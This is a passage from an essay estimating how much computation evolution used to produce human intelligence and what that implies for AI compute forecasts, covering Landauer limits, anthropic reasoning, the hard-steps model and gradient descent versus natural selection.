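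This estimate assumes that one FLOP can simulate one atom for one second, so the total is 10^60 FLOP. (The original post has 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is a typo.) The factor of a million is arbitrary, and there were never 10 billion people alive during the 10^16 seconds. More importantly, one FLOP per second is far too little for each atom. Atoms exert forces on one another, so a simulation has to calculate their interactions as well as each atom's behavior, and this work grows faster than the number of atoms.

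A molecular simulation would thus take much more than 10^60 FLOP, though nobody has a good reason to think that one is necessary. Most of the atoms in a human body are in water, and the path of any particular water molecule makes no difference to the evolution of intelligence. The figure is useful mainly for showing how high the count can go when we include details that don't matter.

### The physical ceiling

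Physics sets a limit on how much computation could have taken place on Earth, whatever we decide to count. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, such as a switch that is on or off. To erase it, we put the switch in the off position regardless of where it was before. Two possible states have become one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the disorder that has disappeared from the switch to reappear somewhere else, as heat. The minimum is:

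energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per degree, T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 degrees, a little warmer than a comfortable room, kT ln 2 is about 3×10^-21 joules.

Ordinary computation constantly erases information. If a computer multiplies two numbers and keeps only the answer, the original numbers can't be recovered. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a rough minimum of 10^-19 joules for one FLOP on 32-bit numbers, which is Landauer's minimum multiplied by 32. Current chips use about 10^-11 joules, a hundred million times more.

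Earth's energy supply limits how much computation evolution could have performed. The planet absorbs about 4×10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates almost exactly as much back into space as heat. Anything that computes on Earth has to use some of that energy before it is radiated away.

4×10^24 joules per year × 10^9 years ÷ 10^-19 joules per FLOP = 4×10^52 FLOP

Life could have reached this total only if every bit of sunlight had gone into perfectly efficient computation, and so the real figure must be far lower. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to estimate how much lower. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe his method, he began with the temperature of deep space, 3 degrees above absolute zero, at which Earth's energy could pay for 10^47 erasures a year. He then made several reductions:

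| Reason for reducing the total | Divide by |
|---|---|
| Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees, not 3 | 100 |
| Each FLOP probably took evolution many erasures | 100 to 1,000 |
| Real systems are less efficient than Landauer's minimum | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution | 100 to 1,000 |

These reductions leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The first reduction is simple physics, but the last two are judgements, and the result is no more certain than they are. The ceiling of 4×10^52 is a separate figure that doesn't depend on these judgements, except slightly on the number of erasures per FLOP.

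Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is well below both. At Landauer's minimum, that much computation would take 10^22 joules, less than the sunlight Earth absorbs in a day. On current chips it would take 10^30 joules, the sunlight Earth absorbs in 250,000 years. Ho and Erdil, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that training runs beyond 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's figure, would probably need radically different hardware, such as computers that recover most of the energy they use.

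We can also use the ceiling to find counts that are too high. Yampolskiy quotes another group's calculation that if all the DNA on Earth were being transcribed at once, living things would process 10^39 letters a second. If processing each letter erased even one bit, this would take at least 3×10^18 watts, more than twenty times the power that Earth absorbs. An enzyme that transcribes DNA reads about 30 letters a second as it moves along, but the calculation seems to go wrong by multiplying the number of letters of DNA on Earth by 30, as if each letter had its own enzyme.

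The molecular estimate can't be dismissed in the same way, even though 10^60 FLOP is tens of millions of times above the ceiling. The ceiling applies to computation that took place on Earth, and simulating a natural process can take much more energy than the process itself. A computer simulating a glass of water, for example, has to calculate the motion of molecules that move without any calculation. Ahuja and Schmidt therefore warn that the energy Earth received might not be enough to power a simulation of Earth. Landauer's rule also sets no minimum, in principle, for a computer that never erases anything, so that every step can be run backwards, though nobody has built a practical one.

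### What counts as a computation?

The Santa Fe Institute claims that life is orders of magnitude more efficient than our supercomputers, measured by dividing the biosphere's rate of computation by the energy arriving in sunlight. Whether this is true depends on what counts as computation. Cotra's estimate is that worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Earth absorbs 1.3×10^17 watts of sunlight, so this is about 8×10^7 FLOP per joule. Current chips manage about 10^11, which makes them about a thousand times more efficient. Mahoney's estimate is 10^50 operations over 3 billion years, or about 8×10^15 operations per joule, which makes life about 80,000 times more efficient than the chips. The results differ because Mahoney counts a bacterium copying its DNA as computation and Cotra does not.

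Physics doesn't determine which answer is correct. Suppose a worm crawls towards food. We could record this as a single fact, that the worm found food and lived. We could also record its position every second, the activity of all 302 neurons, or the movement of every molecule in its body. Each description takes more numbers than the one before, and all are accurate. Ahuja and Schmidt had the same trouble deciding whether decay, extinction or the loss of a gene from a population should count as information processing.

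Measured in coarse units, evolution's computation can look surprisingly small. Livnat and Papadimitriou, whom Yampolskiy quotes, note that there have been only about 10^12 generations since life began, and ask what algorithm could have produced all of nature in so few steps. A mobile phone performs more steps than that in an hour, but each generation involved a huge number of organisms living in parallel, so the two kinds of step are not comparable. The same history also contains 10^41 FLOP of nervous activity and 10^50 operations on DNA, RNA and proteins. The three figures differ because they count different things.

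Carlsmith dealt with a similar problem for the brain by asking how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. For evolution, we could ask how coarse a simulation could be and still produce something that learns and reasons like a human, then count only the events that simulation would have to include. This question is clear, but it is much harder to answer for evolution than for a brain. Researchers can compare the output of a model retina with that of a real one, but they have no equivalent test for a simulation of evolution, because nobody has come close to producing a human-like mind by running one.

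We can still give reasons for including some events and not others. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electricity, so developers don't need to rediscover how cells get their energy, even though much of evolution may have gone into that. For the same reason, we can exclude most of what bacteria did, so the figures based on DNA are a poor guide to what an AI would need. There is a stronger case for including neurons, because natural selection could favour good learners only if animals learned things and behaved differently as a result. A copy of evolution without nervous systems would leave this out.

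Simulating neurons may still leave out too much detail. Cotra's worry about DNA is more serious than her brief mention of it suggests, because it applies mainly to animals with very few neurons, which account for most of her total. She estimates that running a worm's nervous system takes 10,000 FLOP/s. Working out how a mutation changes the worm's growth could easily take more, and without this step a simulation can't determine how the mutation affects the nervous system. If this step took a million FLOP/s per worm, averaged over the worm's life, the total would be 10^43 FLOP.

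Alternatively, the count could include far more detail than developers need. They might only have to evolve a few thousand learners at a time in a world of simple puzzles, with a rough rule for turning genes into neural networks. That would take only a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP, even if Cotra had counted the worms and their synapses perfectly.

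## Does it matter that observers only find themselves where evolution succeeded?

Every estimate of evolution's computation covers only Earth, where evolution produced human intelligence. Perhaps on most planets like Earth, evolution searches for billions of years without producing anything more intelligent than a worm. In that case, 10^41 FLOP is the computation used by a lucky search, and a developer who repeated that search would probably not get human-like intelligence.

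Our own existence doesn't rule out the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves very rarely. Shulman and Bostrom compare a world where it evolves on most planets with life and a world where it evolves on one such planet in 10^1000. In both worlds, everyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only make observations from places that produced observers.

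Suppose that one Earth-like planet in N succeeds. Someone who reran evolution from the beginning would need N attempts on average:

expected cost = N × 10^41 FLOP

If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, the computation needed to reproduce it rises from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. If it succeeds on one in 10^1000, the figure is 10^1041 FLOP, which no physical computer could perform. The lifetime anchor does not change, because a child's brain learns with about 10^24 FLOP however unlikely it was to evolve.

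The multiplication also assumes that developers have to repeat the lucky part. If Earth was lucky in its distance from the Sun, or in getting life started, AI developers don't need that luck again. So N should include only the luck that went into making brains, which means it matters when in Earth's history the luck occurred as well as how much there was.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

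Bats' sonar and human intelligence both evolved on Earth. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman explains why we can safely use this fact to judge how hard sonar was to evolve, but not how hard intelligence was. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or 100% of planets with observers. Finding sonar on Earth then makes the second theory a hundred times as likely as the first. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't favour the theory that intelligence evolves easily in the same way, because observers would find it on their own planet however rarely it evolves.

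Philosophers disagree about whether we can infer anything more than this from our existence. The self-sampling assumption holds that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that, because you exist, you should favour theories in which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Heads creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know the setup, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

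| | Odds before you learn your room | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| Self-indication | 100 to 1 for tails | Even |

Under self-sampling, a low room number is strong evidence for heads, because everyone has a low number after heads but only 1% of people do after tails. Under self-indication, you start out strongly favouring tails because it creates a hundred times as many people, and the low number exactly cancels that preference.

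Suppose a universe has a million Earth-like planets and two theories about it are equally plausible. On the easy theory, nearly all the planets produce intelligent observers, and on the hard theory, only one does. Self-sampling leaves the odds even, because on both theories every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Self-indication makes the easy theory about a million times as likely as the hard one.

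With odds of one in 10^1000, self-indication outweighs almost any other evidence we could find. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favoured the hard theory by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the theory is false.

But the self-indication rule favours a large number of observers like us, not necessarily the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few observers would live on a planet that had taken 4.5 billion years to produce them, or see a sky with no sign of anyone else. Advanced civilisations might also run huge numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. A few such civilisations could use up most of the available resources, so additional ones would add few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication allows intelligence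 to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as the hard theory requires.

Shulman and Bostrom also warn that, under self-indication, anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. In an online discussion of their paper, a commenter replied that the lesson is to be careful with infinity, not to give up the rule. That may be right about infinity, but it is uncomfortable that we can use the rule to settle how hard brains are to evolve while hardly looking at fossils. Self-sampling has its own weakness, because its conclusions can change with the choice of group. In Shulman's version, which treats Earth as a random pick from the planets with civilisations, how hard brains are to evolve remains a question for evidence.

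### Why hard steps end up evenly spaced

Some of that evidence comes from dates. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took roughly as long to appear on Earth as the Sun allows the planet to stay habitable. Nothing obvious connects the two periods. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth, and it would be a coincidence if it usually took about as long as the habitable period. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

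In Carter's model, intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. A step is hard if the average wait for it is longer than T, the time the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete every step, the average gap between steps is T/(n+1), and so is the average time between the last step and the end of habitability.

The spacing is even because a step with a tiny chance per year is about equally likely in any year of the window. A successful history is therefore like n darts thrown at random at a line of length T and numbered from left to right. On average, they cut the line into n+1 equal pieces. If the average waits are b1, b2 and so on up to bn, the chance that a planet completes all the steps in time is about

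T^n ÷ (n! × b1 × b2 × … × bn)

where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. Longer waits reduce the number of planets that succeed, but they don't change where the darts land on the planets that do.

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) compares the evolution of observers to picking five locks in a row within an hour. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the three longest times are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours, and nobody could tell from them that one lock is a hundred times harder than another.

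For Earth, we can start the window 4.2 billion years ago, when there were oceans, and end it a billion years from now, when a brighter Sun will have made complex life impossible. T is then 5.2 billion years. The billion years remaining should be about T/(n+1), so n is about 4 and the average gap is 1.04 billion years. The table compares the model's average dates with the dates that *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives for four candidate steps.

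| Candidate step | Model's average (billion years ago) | Evidence (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.2 | 3.8 or earlier |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2.1 | About 1.8 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.1 | 1.2 or earlier |
| Human intelligence | 0.04 | Present day |

This is a decent match but not a demanding test, because individual steps can easily miss their average dates by a billion years. The number of steps is also uncertain. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), favors five or six. The longest estimate of Earth's remaining time cited in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) is 1.9 billion years, which would give about two steps by the same calculation.

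Timing is better at ruling out a large number of hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, with a fifth of the window still to go (0.8^7 = 0.21). With a hundred steps, the share would be about one in five billion. But N can be large even if there are few hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out that a single step can be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

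### Were the steps hard at all?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how improbable the steps were. They assumed almost nothing at first, giving equal weight to every power of ten for a step's average wait, from roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years. They then updated these weights using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that only planets where observers evolved have anyone to study fossils. For the four steps in the table above, the weights changed as follows.

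| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four steps | Weight before the dates | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

Taken at face value, odds of one in 10^12 would raise the evolution anchor to 10^53 FLOP. But only part of this result comes from the dates. They are evidence against very short waits, because a step that usually takes a million years should not have taken a billion. But they fit an average wait of a hundred billion years about as well as a much longer one, so the probability of extremely low odds depends on the range of waits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed at the start. They acknowledge that the upper limit of this range is arbitrary. In a three-step version, they would have had to cap the average wait at about 40 billion years to give even a 10%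 probability to a success rate above one in ten, and they consider that cap unreasonably low.

Three of the four steps are also irrelevant to AI. Training a neural network doesn't require evolving a cell nucleus, for example, so most of the improbability in the table could be real without increasing the compute estimate.

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the steps was hard. They suggest that humans appeared late because Earth took billions of years to become habitable for animals like us, largely due to the slow buildup of oxygen. Intelligence might then have evolved fairly soon after it became possible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of this idea by ruling out the last two steps until there was enough oxygen. They also ruled out intelligence until vertebrates lived on land. Short waits became more plausible, but more than 60% of the weight stayed on odds worse than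 one in 10^12. The researchers' starting range accounts for much of this result too.

People usually call an evolutionary step improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that easy steps can look unique too. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have known about them. A successful innovation can also prevent repeats, by filling the available niche or destroying the conditions that made it possible. Human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives before our own species drove the others to extinction.

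Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, and they grant that their five leading candidates are about as evenly spaced as his model predicts, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. Watson's reply, *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), keeps the hard steps but adds slow changes in the environment. If the planet needed 1.5 billion years in total to respond to earlier steps, his best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. He thinks telescopes could help settle the dispute. He counts photosynthesis that releases oxygen as a hard step, so he expects oxygen-rich atmospheres to be very rare, while the alternative predicts them on most planets where life has had enough time.

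Even clear results from the telescopes would provide little evidence about how often human-like brains evolve. If oxygen turned out to be common on other planets, the step from simple animals to people could still be rare, and a developer might have to repeat that step.

### What octopuses, crows and apes can tell us

The best evidence for that part of the history is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently. Observers are bound to find that every ability they needed evolved among their own ancestors, but not necessarily in other lineages. When an ability also evolved independently in other lineages, that is evidence that it wasn't very hard to evolve.

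The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses later evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, seem to perform about as well as apes on several tests. Chimpanzees are weaker evidence that intelligence evolved independently, because they inherited most of theirs from ancestors they share with us.

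If getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal took a one-in-a-million accident, we would expect to find clever animals only in our own line. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count octopuses and crows as evidence that this stretch of evolution was not very difficult. The argument assumes that evolution could have built on those animals' kind of cleverness. A chess program beats every human player, but nobody can turn it into a scientist with a few adjustments, and an octopus's brain might be a similar dead end.

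Convergence is much weaker evidence about what came earlier. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and every clever animal inherited one. Shared inheritance can make later successes look more independent than they were. Eyes, for example, evolved in many separate lineages, but all of them use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which their common ancestor, a worm, already had. That worm may also have had some obscure feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to extend, and all its descendants would have benefited. Such luck would matter to a developer who had to find an equally extensible design.

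The evidence from convergent evolution also doesn't extend to the step from the intelligence of crows and apes to that of humans, because no other living species has made it. But the first species to develop technology is likely to spread across the planet and leave no room for another. Observers would therefore usually find themselves alone even if the step were easy, so the lack of a second example isn't evidence that it was hard.

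Dates give a little evidence about how many hard steps came after the human and chimpanzee lines separated, about 6 million years ago. In the four-step model, the chance that the third hard step also falls within those 6 million years is under half a percent, so Shulman and Bostrom allow at most one hard step since the split.

Whether evolution had to take an improbable step to produce us depends on when that step first became possible. If only an ape could take it, evolution completed it within a few million years of having suitable apes, which is suspiciously fast for a step that should usually take billions. Watson, however, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. On that view, the step had been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened, and our arrival could easily have been a rare accident.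 *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how such an accident might happen in a brain with one component that ordinary selection can improve and another that does an important job badly. By luck, a far better version of the second component appears, and selection then quickly adapts everything around it.

The limit on recent steps depends on the model's assumptions too. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) add to the model disasters that can undo a step. If disasters hit complex life harder than simple life, the hard steps on successful planets cluster closer to the present, and several could have happened in the last 500 million years.

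The dating method can also miss the role of luck entirely. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet, the first design to appear takes over, and only one design in a million can ever lead to human-like thought. Successful planets would then have the same timetable as if every design worked, and nothing in their fossils would reveal that N was a million.

### How much the luck adds

Since nothing in the record puts a firm upper limit on N, some people who discuss the evolution anchor worry that it can't serve as a ceiling. One answer is that multiplying by N is too pessimistic, because it assumes that every failed attempt ends when its planet becomes uninhabitable and that the next attempt starts from nothing. A simulated planet can stay habitable indefinitely, so a developer could leave one running and keep the steps it had already completed.

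The formula for the chance of success shows how much this saves. The table gives the average length of a single uninterrupted run, in planetary windows, assuming the steps are equally hard.

| Hard steps | If one planet in 10^6 succeeds | If one planet in 10^20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1.4×10^10 |
| 4 | 57 | 180,000 |

With four steps and N at a million, a long run would take about 6×10^42 FLOP instead of 10^47, if each window takes 10^41. But a long run saves very little if most of the improbability lies in a single step, and the dates leave room for only one or two hard steps since the first nervous systems. It would help even less if success depended on a lucky choice of design at the outset, because a run that began with the wrong design could continue forever without success.

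The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh the possible values of N, where N counts only luck that developers would have to repeat. Suppose we start by giving equal weight to each power of ten, from N = 1 up to some limit, and multiply the computation estimate by the full factor of N. Self-sampling doesn't change these weights, but self-indication divides each one by N, because a theory in which evolution succeeds on a tenth as many planets has a tenth as many observers.

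| Largest N considered | Rule | Median estimate (FLOP) | Average estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | Self-sampling | 10^42 | 4×10^42 |
| 10^2 | Self-indication | 10^41 | 3×10^41 |
| 10^6 | Self-sampling | 10^44 | 1.6×10^46 |
| 10^6 | Self-indication | 10^41 | 6×10^41 |
| 10^24 | Self-sampling | 10^53 | 4×10^63 |
| 10^24 | Self-indication | 10^41 | 2×10^42 |

Under self-indication, the median doesn't move and the average rises by a factor of about 20 at most. Simulated observers could raise that limit by a few powers of ten, because theories on which intelligence is moderately rare would then lose few observers. Under self-sampling, the size of the adjustment depends almost entirely on the largest N we are willing to consider. Someone could cap N at a hundred, which raises the median tenfold, if they think octopuses and crows show that little luck was needed after the first nervous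 systems, and doubt that those nervous systems were special. There is no clear cap for someone who suspects a rare accident in the origin of the first neurons or in the last few million years.

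## How much of evolution's search could engineers skip?

Allowing for luck can only raise the evolution anchor. The arguments for lowering it start from the fact that nobody designed evolution to find intelligence, so most of its computation may have contributed nothing to the human brain.

The most obvious way to save computation is to simulate fewer animals. Animals multiply until they run short of food or space, and Cotra thinks their populations were probably far too large for an efficient search. If a million worms could have done the job of 10^21, the total would fall from 10^41 to 10^26 FLOP, the computation in a hundred human lifetimes. But a smaller population doesn't help if the search depends on a rare mutation. A mutation that occurs once in 10^12 births takes about a million generations to appear among a million worms, so engineers would still have to simulate 10^12 births.

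Survival is also a noisy test of a brain. Suppose better learning raises an animal's average number of offspring from 1 to 1.01, and luck typically moves the actual number up or down by one. We would have to compare about 80,000 animals of each kind for the difference to be twice its typical error. An engineer can instead give two learners the same tasks and compare their scores.

Most selection also favoured things other than intelligence, such as digestion, camouflage and resistance to disease. The estimate therefore depends heavily on when selection for human-like thinking began. If it began when our line separated from the chimpanzees', counting ten million human brains over six million years gives 2×10^36 FLOP. That is 50,000 times less than Cotra's total, and it is still too high because early brains were smaller. However, this count starts with an ape that could already learn well.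 If Cotra is right that selection improved learning over hundreds of millions of generations, most of that improvement came before the apes.

Engineers have already produced some abilities with less computation than evolution used. At 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's animals perform as much computation in a hundredth of a second as AlphaStar's whole training run used. Cotra points out that if engineers and evolution needed the same computation to produce the same abilities, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. This is good evidence that engineers don't need the full 10^41 FLOP to produce skills such as recognising objects or controlling movement. It is weaker evidence about the ability to learn efficiently, which AlphaStar lacked.

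### A few bits per generation

We can also measure evolution's progress by how much information selection adds to a population. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define this as the difference between what selection produces and what chance would have produced without it. If selection reliably puts one particular letter at a place in the DNA where any of four could have been, it has added two bits. They proved an upper limit:

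bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the number of individuals, and C is the cost of selection, which measures how much fitness varies among them. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. With 10,000 sexually reproducing animals and an illustrative C of 0.01, the limit is 200 bits.

Actual gains can be much smaller. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 in which one version of a gene raised fitness by 5%. After 500 generations, selection had added less than one bit of information to the genotype.

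The human genome holds 6 billion bits. If our ancestors had one generation a year for 600 million years, and selection filled the entire genome in that time, it added an average of roughly ten bits per generation. The real figure is probably much lower, because much of the sequence is random and our ancestors already had genomes before they had neurons. Also, only some of the information concerns the brain.

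Dividing 10^41 FLOP by 6 billion bits gives about 2×10^31 FLOP per bit, or nearly 20 million human lifetimes of computation. This figure overstates the waste, since the same computation also shaped every other species. It also ignores the selection needed to maintain information that mutations keep erasing.

The limit on information doesn't explain why evolution needed so many animals. With the same C of 0.01, a population of 500 could in principle gain ten bits per generation, though it isn't guaranteed to find the right ten. A larger population can gain more in total, but the limit stays at 0.02 bits per animal. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits David MacKay with showing that a population can gain information faster through sexual reproduction, which mixes parents' genes, than through asexual reproduction.

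### What gradient descent gets from each test

Gradient descent gets more information from each test than trial and error does, because it calculates how every parameter contributed to the error. When a network predicts the wrong word, the calculation shows which way to adjust each parameter and estimates how much a small change would help. This takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction. Finding the same directions by trial and error would require changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the network after each change, or a billion reruns for a network with a billion parameters.

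But the billion directions all come from the same example, so they don't contain a billion bits of new information. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. That is still much more than the one bit gained from knowing whether an animal survived, and the network can get another word almost immediately.

Gradient descent's advantage shrinks when feedback is rare. If a system runs a company for five years and the company fails, no simple calculation traces the failure back to a particular decision. Gradient descent also needs a network to work on, and it can't find a good learner if no setting of that network's parameters produces one.

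Gradient descent is a far more efficient search than natural selection, which is a reason to reject 10^41 FLOP as an estimate of the computation human-like AI needs. But in 2020 it still learned far less efficiently than a person, so 10^24 FLOP may not be enough.

### Writing the learner instead of searching for it

Engineers might not need an automated search for the learning algorithm. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes predicts that they will write it themselves. He compares the genome to the code for a training run, childhood to the run itself, and an adult to the trained model. In his analogy, programmers take the place of evolution, and unlike evolution, they can understand what they are building.

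Historical examples support his view. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds without breeding generations of flying machines, and people invented all the familiar learning algorithms. Byrnes says that even meta-learning research mostly adjusts settings within algorithms that people designed. AlphaStar's learning procedure had many parts, and people wrote all of them, except perhaps the values of some settings. These examples show how engineers prefer to work, but none of these learning algorithms learned as efficiently as a child.

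Byrnes also says that automated search works best when each candidate is quick to test and the answer is too complicated for a person to write down. A program that labels photographs meets both conditions, because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. A learning algorithm suits search less well, because it can take weeks to test on a supercomputer and, he thinks, works by fairly simple principles, such as that large things consist of smaller things.

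If each candidate learner has to learn everything from scratch, as Byrnes thinks an infant does, he expects one test to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. A project could then get only dozens of bits of information from its tests, enough to adjust a few settings but not to invent an unfamiliar algorithm. Programmers would look at what went wrong and try to fix it instead of waiting for an automatic procedure to make random changes.

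An algorithm found by automated search might also run very slowly. For example, if a learner needed a memory that its programmers hadn't thought to provide, the search could build a crude one out of matrix multiplications, but it would be far slower than the computer's built-in memory. Byrnes thinks such inefficiencies could make the learner orders of magnitude slower, and the search itself would also require computation.

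He considers his case weakest for a system whose training gives it knowledge of the world and an ability to keep learning at once. He thinks these goals conflict. If training rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook, the model can succeed by learning from the book during the test or by knowing the answers beforehand. The more it already knows, the less it gains from learning well. Developers could reduce this conflict by inventing subjects that appear nowhere else in the training data, so a model would have to learn them on the spot. The conflict may therefore make such training harder, but it doesn't rule it out.

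His argument about slow tests is a convincing reason why nobody would choose to rerun evolution. But engineers may still need a long search if nobody can work out how to write the learner they need.

### What if only a long search finds it?

Cotra thinks a single transformative model would probably need to learn as efficiently as a person. To speed up the economy by taking over a wide range of jobs, it would have to learn new work as quickly as an employee does, and to speed up science, it would have to master problems on which there is little or no training data. She doubted that researchers would soon write such a learner by hand.

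Byrnes compares the missing learner to GPT-3, which nobody had built by 2015 because nobody had invented the transformer yet. That is a reasonable explanation for the delay, but people could still give it after another fifty years of failure, so we can learn little from it about how close the invention is.

His explanation for evolution's slowness is that a good learning algorithm may achieve little in a small brain, or with rewards that don't encourage an animal to use it well. Sharing ideas and listening to them also depend on each other, so early humans had little reason to start doing either. Evolution might therefore have found most of the algorithm long before any animal could build a civilisation with it. In that case, much of the 600 million years went into finding circumstances in which the algorithm was useful, and engineers can supply those directly.

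If a long search is necessary, it doesn't have to resemble natural selection. Cotra imagines a population of AI agents that compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes that each last years of their experience. Gradient descent or an evolutionary method would adjust the agents to do better over each episode as a whole. In a very small version of this, OpenAI had teams of agents play hide-and-seek, and the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. A model could also spend years of its experience trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before anyone judged the result.

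Even that search could fail, because gradient descent makes small improvements and can get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even if a much better one exists elsewhere. Evolutionary programming also had a discouraging record when Yampolskiy reviewed it in 2018. One group ran an evolutionary search for almost 29 days on a 1,000-node computer and got two patentable inventions. Yampolskiy regards even the field's best results as optimisation rather than new software, and attributes most of its progress to faster computers. If efficient learning requires a long search, developers may not yet have a method that would find it with 10^41 FLOP.

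### The less you know, the more you search

Yudkowsky thinks the computation needed for human-level AI depends on how much its designers understand about algorithms and cognition. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he imagines arguing with Moravec in 1988. He says the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec can extrapolate the growth in computing power from a graph, but Yudkowsky says we know almost nothing about how knowledge changes the amount required.

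This suggests that designers with partial knowledge of how learning works would need an amount of computation between evolution's and a single lifetime's. Those who understood nothing about learning might have to search about as blindly as evolution did, while those with an infant's learning algorithm could train it with about one lifetime's computation. Better methods would bring the requirement closer to the lifetime anchor.

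A lifetime's computation needn't be the minimum, either. Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough designer could build a mind as powerful as a human's that used fewer FLOP/s than the brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A computer chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. It can do the work of a thousand simultaneous steps by taking them in turn, but a thousand slow processors generally can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last.

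Because the remaining gap is so large, the rate of improvement matters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the 2026 retrospective, puts algorithmic progress at 200% a year, compared with the 30% that Cotra assumed. At 200%, the compute requirement would fall threefold every year and take about 36 years to drop from 10^41 to 10^24 FLOP, compared with about 150 years at 30%. This is only an illustration, because training familiar kinds of model with less compute doesn't necessarily bring anyone closer to a better kind of learner.

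Yudkowsky's position is hard to dispute as a description, but it doesn't give a number. To get one, we have to identify which parts of evolution's search today's methods replace and which remain.

### Cotra's middle estimates

Cotra's three neural network anchors can serve as guesses of this kind. They all assume that engineers can replace mutation and selection with gradient descent, and they differ only in how long each test of a brain-sized network has to last (the horizon length). Her formula multiplies the model's FLOP per second of experience, here 10^16, by the horizon length and the number of data points. Each data point is one horizon of experience, and the number needed depends on the model's parameter count.

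To estimate the number of parameters, Cotra looked at existing networks, which typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thought a transformative model would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, roughly the range of human speech, reading and reaction times. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s has about 3×10^14 parameters, similar to the number of synapses in a brain.

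For a model of that size, her middle estimate for the medium horizon implies roughly 10^14 data points:

10^16 FLOP/s × 32,000 seconds × 10^14 data points ≈ 3×10^34 FLOP

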